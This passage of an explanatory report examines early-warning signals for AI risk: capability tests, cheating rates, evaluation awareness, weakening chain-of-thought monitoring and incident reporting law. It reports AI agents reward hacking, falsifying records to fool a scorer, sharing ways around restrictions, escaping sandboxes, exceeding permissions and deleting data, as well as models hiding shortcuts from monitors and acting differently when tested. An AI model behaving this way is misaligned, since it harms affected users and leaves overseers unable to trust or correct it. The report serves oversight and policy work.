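In other cases, records may have existed that nobody read. In a September 2 letter, Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected outbound network traffic before July 23, whether the companies had collected network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that Anthropic's previous reply had not addressed the question. Anthropic had acknowledged in July that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly,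 but that does not establish which logs they kept or whether anyone looked at them.

A network log records a connection whether or not the model thinks it is real, so it could have revealed the open connection even in the Mythos 5 run, where the model's reasoning would have misled a monitor. But someone would still have had to believe the log. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer.

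## Tests of models: how well measured abilities and behaviour warn

Tests can warn earlier than logs and transcripts of what a model has already done, because a company can give the model dangerous tasks in a closed environment before anyone outside uses it. Ability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and behaviour tests measure what it tends to do without being asked. A high score on an ability test is hard to fake if the testers rule out cheating, but a model can score well on a behaviour test by recognising that it is being tested and behaving better than it otherwise would.

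### How companies test for dangerous abilities

A company starts from the threshold in its safety framework and looks for tasks that only a model close to that threshold could complete. For hacking, the easiest tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. In harder tests, the model must write a working attack from a description of a known flaw in real software, or carry out a complete intrusion in a simulated network. Testers give the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts, because otherwise a capable model would look weak. Experts then judge whether the results mean the model has reached the threshold.

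The alarm has to come before the model gets there, with a margin like the buffer below Google's critical levels. That margin is easiest to express in months of normal progress:

margin ≥ months between tests + months to strengthen safeguards + error of the test

If a company tests every three months, needs two months to strengthen its safeguards and has tests that may be off by two months, it should raise the alarm when a model is still seven months of progress short of the threshold.

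The error can be much larger than two months. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. Six months earlier GPT-5 had managed about three hours, so METR's central estimates were doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 11 months, which is more than the whole margin in the example.

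### Claude Mythos Preview and the size of a jump

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked the claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It combined the scores into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

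A jump of that size would immediately use up the seven-month margin in the example. To allow for one such jump as well as normal progress, a company would need a margin of about 14 months, which for most abilities would mean raising the alarm now.

The jump had been hard to see for two reasons. Several benchmarks were close to their maximum score, so a much better model could gain only a few points. Some sceptics had also looked only at an early version of Mythos Preview, which scored close to GPT-5.5, and not at the much stronger version that went to outside organisations in April. A company can make the same mistake about its own model if it tests an early version and then keeps training.

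Epoch AI was less sure how much the model had improved at finding flaws. The available benchmarks for searching source code could no longer distinguish the best models, so it counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's security programme provided up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. The count reflects effort as well as ability, and the only way to separate them is to give an older model the same budget.

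The evidence on attacks is firmer because it doesn't come only from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of AISI's simulated intrusions in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

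Anthropic responded to this signal by restricting who could use the model, before anyone had reported harm. This restriction addressed misuse but could not prevent accidents in Anthropic's own tests, such as Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI warned about an upcoming model, Astra, in August 2026 and made its first Critical designation in September.

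| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for hacking |
| August 6 | After a few days of tests, it concludes that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| August 7 | It announces this and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 28 | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | It designates Astra as Critical |
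| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the alarm came quickly because the company acted when it could not rule the ability out, without waiting for proof. Waiting would have delayed the response by almost four weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the framework required the slowdown.

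The proof took that long partly because standard tests were no longer informative. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack known flaws in a browser component. Astra might have seen some answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and combined several operating system flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control.

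This is the clearest case so far of a threshold working as intended. OpenAI had set both the threshold and the response in advance, the tests gave a warning, and some work stopped. The company also had about six months' notice that Critical might be next, counting from the first High model.

Still, OpenAI itself judged both the danger and whether its safeguards were adequate, and it released Astra two days after the designation. One safeguard is training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish control indicators like this one, but OpenAI gave no minimum acceptable rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement is enough.

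The threshold also gave no warning of the Hugging Face breach. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and one other model, but not Astra. Ability thresholds are based on an estimate of how capable a model must be to do severe harm. In this breach, a less capable model did a lot of harm with its safeguards off and a weak sandbox around it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

A company could set its margin from forecasts instead of past trends. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that most predicted progress that was too slow. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

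| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

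The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd attributes part of his error to reading test scores on the wrong scale. When scores grow at a steady proportional rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A company that sets its margin in percentage points may feel comfortable with a model that scores 5% when the threshold is 20%, but two doublings would take the model to the threshold.

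These misses are less independent than they look because they all cover the same period. Progress in that period ran faster than its earlier trend, so forecasters who expected a return to that trend were wrong about everything at once. If progress slowed, they could all be wrong in the other direction. Forecasts about the wider economy held up better. Most people expected no large effect on employment or output by now, and there has been none. The recent record is still a good reason to widen the safety margin, because a margin that is too wide causes some delay, while one that is too narrow can fail completely.

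Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. He used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate how long a task can be before AI's success rate drops below 80%. After an adjustment in the models' favour, he got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Real work comes with unclear instructions and no automatic check of the result, and benchmarks leave most of that out.

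Todd and Naam can both be right, since one compares forecasts with test scores and the other compares test scores with work. Which matters more depends on the danger. A company that wants AI to do its research needs work it can rely on. An attacker can often try again until something works, and the computer under attack shows whether it did. If each attempt has only a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

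1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

For hacking, then, an 80% success rate is far too demanding as a warning level, and benchmark scores may be the better guide.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

If AI makes AI research faster, every margin shrinks, because the same number of months holds more progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks this through the share of real research tasks that agents complete without help:

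| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

Some of the apparent improvement in agents may be an illusion. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a company delegated only those two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise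 from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Testing agents on the same tasks every few months would remove this problem, at least until the answers leaked into training data.

Success on short tasks is also weak evidence of an ability to do research as a whole. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study, led from Princeton, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and when their own reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work.

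A more direct measure is whether models are improving faster than before. METR investigated this at Anthropic and concluded, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the difference. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. He also criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest large model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google, though parts of the work are becoming automated.

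The top of METR's range is a tripling, which is also Forethought's threshold for a pause, although the two use different measures and starting dates. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up. If METR's central estimate is right, a company could double its rate of progress, and so halve the time its safety margins last, without reaching either threshold.

The source of ideas may be an earlier warning sign than speed. According to Infobae, the OpenAI researchers who handled the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. This evidence comes from a handful of interviews, and colleagues in other areas still credited people with everything. But repeating the interviews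 would take little effort, and they cover the part of the work that still depends most on people.

### Cheating rates

Tests of behaviour measure what a model does with its abilities. The most common measure is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for leading models across 25 scenarios that gave agents a chance to exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, which makes them more independent than the developers' own figures.

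The nearly eightyfold gap between best and worst is too large to be chance, but small differences near the top mean less. If the 25 scenarios count equally, a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

CheatBench, a test built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced very different results. It measures how often models take shortcuts, such as looking up a hidden answer key. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Opus 5.5 did best with 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 39%, while Grok reached 78%. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39% of the time, although OpenAI's models took the top places in Gray Swan's. The two groups may have tested different versions, but even so, a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. Mantas Mazeika,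 one of CheatBench's developers, said a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

Some evidence suggests that cheating leads to worse behaviour. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (roughly, "AI cheating-rate test results are out") cites research Anthropic published in August, which found that models that learn to cheat in training later develop more serious misaligned behaviour. The Hugging Face breach also began with agents looking for a way round a test.

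Nobody has shown that a published rate predicts incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table and the best-known breakouts. That doesn't refute the measure, because the breakouts involved older models, and both companies searched their records and published what they found. A company that never searched would have no breakouts to report, even if some had occurred. The number of incidents also depends on how much a model is used. A model that cheats in 0.8% of ten million tasks does so 80,000 times, which is more than the roughly 63,000 times for a model that cheats in 62.8% of 100,000 tasks. Almost all of those cases would be harmless, and the rate does not show which ones would cause harm.

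OpenAI came closer to a useful test after the breach. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been working on, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Sol's rate would have been a strong warning if OpenAI had run the test in June. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran. Even after 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

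A fair trial would be simple to design. Testers would publish the rate they measured for each model before its release, and companies would then report incidents per million runs, which they do not currently publish. Anyone could then check whether the models with high measured rates caused more incidents.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell, or suspects, that it is in a test, and may act differently as a result. The clues can be an invented company name, an oddly convenient loophole or a task that nobody would really need done. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others. If it recognises 60% of tests, its measured rate is

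0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

If its successor recognises 90% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by two-thirds, to 2.9%, even though users would see no change.

Newer models seem better at noticing when they are being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reads Google's safety report as showing much higher evaluation awareness in that model than in its predecessor, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In one test, Argon decided against a deceptive approach, reasoning that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." The model behaved well, but its stated reason would not apply where it expected no researchers to be reading.

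A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may act more recklessly than it would in ordinary use. Awareness of being tested can also affect measures of ability, since a model could fail on purpose to seem harmless. Google examines this possibility in its assessment of whether Argon could help with chemical and biological weapons.

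Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work and by reporting results separately for runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test. If results differ greatly between these runs and the rest, readers have little reason to trust the overall rate. Separate reporting only works for suspicions that the model writes down.

### The decline of visible reasoning

Much of the monitoring that companies added in 2026 relies on a model's chain of thought. This is a valuable signal because models often write out what they are about to do, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach did, but it is easy to damage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%,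 but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall would have looked like a success to anyone tracking only what monitors could read.

The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts, which is easier to learn than to stop taking them. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can catch a shortcut only if the model mentions it, so the best hit rate such a monitor could achieve fell from about 89% to about 64%, and its alarms became rarer. Anyone who judged safety by the number of alarms would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer. Google found the problem because it could compare what the model wrote with what it did, and it cites the episode as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

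Google's accident affected one run, and the company could identify and correct it, but a slower change is affecting the whole field. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in July, so the lack of alerts there was weaker evidence that the agents were behaving well than it seemed.

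Fewer alerts can mean that models behave better, that they write less, or that nobody is watching part of their work. A company can tell these apart only if it has a second source, such as network logs or checks of finished work, and regularly compares it with the alerts. The share of known misbehaviour that a model never mentions is a good leading indicator because it rises while the monitor still catches most cases, which leaves time to build an alternative.

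### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests of consumer products can fail when staff have a warning but trust more favourable numbers instead. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

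According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model before release had said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and in a trial comparing the old and new versions, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model without a test for sycophancy that could have resolved the conflicting evidence.

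The trial was a poor test for sycophancy because people tend to like an assistant that agrees with them, so a more sycophantic model could score better. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The company was using users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so two favourable results should have counted as little more evidence than one.

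A lagging indicator finally revealed the problem, when users complained and posted examples of the model's flattery. Over the weekend, OpenAI's staff reviewed these reactions and early usage data, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. They could respond quickly because the fault was visible to anyone who used the product and the company still had the earlier model. The same response would not work for a model that hid its behaviour or did something irreversible within a weekend.

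The testers' unease was the only early warning in the case, and it failed because nobody had decided beforehand what action it should trigger. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when user trials look good. How well that rule works will depend on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published that rate.

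## Incident reports: what regulators and the public can see

Test results, alerts and logs mostly stay inside the company that produced them. Outsiders depend on what companies disclose voluntarily or report by law, and on what researchers and journalists find. Incident registers collect the information that becomes public, and researchers have begun to search it for conditions that come before failures.

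### How incident registers are built

The best-known general registers are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the two registers' rules. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, and its monitor lists possible harms separately as hazards. The monitor groups news stories automatically, and AI writes the summaries. A typical entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), describes an accident that shut down a rental-management platform for 30 hours.

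Registers for agents are smaller and more selective. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR lists cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and grades each for overreach and deception. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader catalogue that also includes weaknesses researchers have demonstrated but nobody has exploited.

| Register | Source of entries | What qualifies | Entries | Main bias |
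|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, editors' searches of the news | Alleged harm or near harm | About 1,500 | What the press covers and editors look for |
| OECD monitor | News stories, grouped automatically | Harm, or a hazard that could cause it | Over 14,000 | What the press covers |
| METR's list | METR's own tests, company documents, anonymous company reports | Agent deliberately acts against its user's intentions | 44 | Companies that publish most |
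| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records | A failure or weakness specific to agents, with a supporting quotation | 487 | What security researchers choose to test |

The OECD figure comes from Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. A fifth register, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, has recorded only 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026). They include deleted databases, break-ins, financial transactions and agents interfering with shutdown controls. The number of known agent incidents depends on who is counting, since *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found 695 agent cases in two general registers.

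The biases can reverse the apparent ranking of companies. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from safety reports that Anthropic published with its models, so a company that published nothing would look better. In the Agent Incident Registry, 285 of the 487 records are weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks and failures in actual use, and 179 of those involved real harm. The overall share involving real harm, 38%, depends mainly on how many such weaknesses researchers published.

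General registers have a different gap. They contain few incidents from before deployment, although most of the agent breakouts of 2026 happened at that stage, in tests and training. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies only 2% of the AI Incident Database's entries as pre-deployment. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups just 11 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

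Some entries are also wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 agent incidents against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of the two, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

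### What a rising count means

The number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and how many failures anyone reports:

reports = tasks × failure rate × share reported

In this invented example, reports double from 20 to 40 for three different reasons:

| | Tasks | Failures per million tasks | Share reported | Reports | Reports per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
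| First year | 10 million | 100 | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| More use | 20 million | 100 | 2% | 40 | 2 |
| More attention | 10 million | 100 | 4% | 40 | 4 |
| More failures | 10 million | 200 | 2% | 40 | 4 |

Dividing the number of incident reports by the number of tasks AI systems perform shows whether growth in use explains a rise in reports. If the rate per task also rises, the systems may be failing more often, or greater attention may be leading people to report more of the failures. Telling these apart requires the share of incidents reported to stay the same, which usually takes a legal duty to report under fixed rules.

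California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, but safety may still have improved, because incidents per million miles appeared to fall. That decline was not statistically significant.

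Agent incidents have no such denominator. Wang and colleagues found 199 incidents suitable for their study, 63 first reported in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Attacks rose only from 50 to 59, while incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Growth in use alone should have raised both by similar proportions, so it probably isn't the full explanation. Agents may have become more likely to overstep, but companies also began searching their old records after the Hugging Face breach, and those searches mostly turn up incidents without an attacker.

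Editors can create a cluster too. Atherton noticed AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press, which added a group of older cases to the summer's total. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Even a small count is more informative when it has a proper denominator. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July, or about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions that this is not a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. But if the institute repeated the same test on each new model, a rise from 8% to 20% would be better evidence of worsening behaviour than a rise in press reports.

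### Conditions that recur across incidents

Registers could still be useful if the incidents in them had a common precursor. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, looked for one in 22 incidents in which an agent exceeded, or tried to exceed, its operator's permissions. For each, he asked the same questions, including whether the agent could have completed its task by permitted means, whether it tried to stop, and what let it get past its limits.

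In six of the 22 incidents, the task was impossible within the permitted scope. For nine others, the reports don't include enough information to tell. In 13 incidents, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help, and for five there is no information about stopping. In 19 incidents, agents had open internet access from an environment that was meant to be isolated.

Bouke's model shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. At each attempt, an agent may finish the task, stop safely, go out of scope or keep trying. If it cannot finish and has no limit on attempts, then

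chance of eventually going out of scope = e ÷ (e + g)

where e is the chance of going out of scope at each attempt and g is the chance of stopping safely. If both are 1%, the agent eventually goes out of scope half the time. If g rises to 9%, it does so only 10% of the time, although it is no less inclined to break the rules at any one attempt. The value of e also depends on the environment, since an agent that tries a locked door has no effect outside.

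An experiment that Bouke cites supports the importance of letting an agent stop. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, but 9% of the time when it could refer a task to a person. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into an outside system in January had tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so was faulty. It tried to give up seven more times. A company could easily set an alarm for repeated attempts to quit, and the alarm could go off while the agent is still running.

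It is harder to establish whether an impossible task is a good warning sign. Between 27% and 68% of the tasks in the audit were impossible, depending on how many of the nine unclear ones were. The false-alarm rate is unknown, because Bouke studied only tasks that led to incidents. The best comparison so far comes from only one OpenAI test, in which agents discussed unsolved tasks far more often than solved ones.

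Open internet access has a much higher hit rate, at 86%, but it would be useless as a warning because only six of the 141,006 runs with possible internet access in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in or similar harm. It is better to treat open access as a fault to repair than as a sign that harm is coming.

Wang and colleagues tested causes directly by building 108 offline replications from their 199 suitable incidents. Almost all had a matching control that lacked only the supposed cause. In one replication, an agent has to fix a bug in an application whose tests use the live database, so running the tests erases real records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Five current models ran each version at least three times, and software checked whether harm had occurred.

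The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The agents were usually doing what they had been asked and overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database. A warning that named the hazard reduced the harm rate for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

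The team also recreated the first step of the Hugging Face breach. It gave 70 agents separate workspaces and gave only half of them a key they needed. When a settings file mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for it there, the first within about a minute. When the file listed a read-only server instead, none of the 70 posted. In another version, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though a rule forbade messages to other agents.

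The researchers reproduced 89% of the 108 cases, but the five current models reproduced only 57. Another 39 worked only with older or weaker models, or after changes such as more time or a missing product detail. When a different AI model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, the two versions agreed on only six. The large gap between hazard and control is more convincing than the 89% figure because it appeared in every model.

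Together, the studies identify usable precursors in the conditions of the work rather than in the agent: an impossible task, no working way to stop, a shared channel, or access to live systems. A company can check for all of these before a run starts, but a regulator normally learns about them only afterwards, if at all.

### What companies must report

The main laws begin with harm. Sidhu and colleagues set out their terms:

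| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system, to national authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |

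The New York figure is the one the governor's office gave when she signed the law in December 2025.

California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

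According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. That is understandable given the definitions, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest fit because some agents falsified records of their actions. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and someone would also have had to judge that the falsification materially raised the risk of catastrophe for the breach to qualify.

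OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and has no billion-dollar minimum, so a break-in that forced a company to rebuild a third of its infrastructure fits that definition much more easily. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make companies routinely share lessons with each other.

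A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a company knows what happened. In one case in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on August 11, and disclosed it 44 days after that, on September 24. A 15-day limit between detection and disclosure would have cut the total delay from 98 days to 69.

Outsiders often find incidents first. In September, researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI agents had left about 18,000 messages on a German programmers' wiki, where they swapped test answers and ways around their restrictions. Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) quotes one researcher who believes OpenAI knew about the incident and had not disclosed it. OpenAI said it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report.

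### Federal guidance and subpoenas

The US government moved towards its own reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa forms. The White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

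On October 16, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Cases in which an agent follows an outside attacker's instructions fall under ordinary cybersecurity instead.

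By these definitions, the Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident, and the May sightings at OpenAI were at least near misses. Under the guidance, companies should also keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. But the guidance is voluntary, and because it deals mainly with training and testing, it leaves out much of what happens to ordinary users.

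Investigators can demand information that companies do not have to report. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late September over incidents involving its models, ITWeb reports, although the company did not have to report the largest of them to the state's emergency office. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

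Investigators can subpoena internal messages that no company would volunteer, including those that show who saw an alert and what they decided. But investigators need a reason to start asking, which limits the value of subpoenas as early warning. They also look for evidence of a past violation, which may differ from the evidence needed to prevent the next failure.

### Proposals for better reporting

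GovAI makes seven proposals, and each addresses a gap that has already appeared:

| Proposal | A gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in May, and no harm had yet followed |
| Include training, testing and internal use | 21 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit happened there |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The outside study of the Hugging Face breach excluded what OpenAI's staff saw in May |
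| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic's disabled biological-weapons filters left no record of alerts |
| Pilot a safe harbour, or legal protection, for early and candid reports | Companies fear that reports will become evidence against them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | OpenAI repaired a server and restarted the same tests |

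An independent investigation needs more than a company's summary. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigation like this could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says developers should also keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools. Without them, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent misunderstood a request or followed hidden instructions on a web page.

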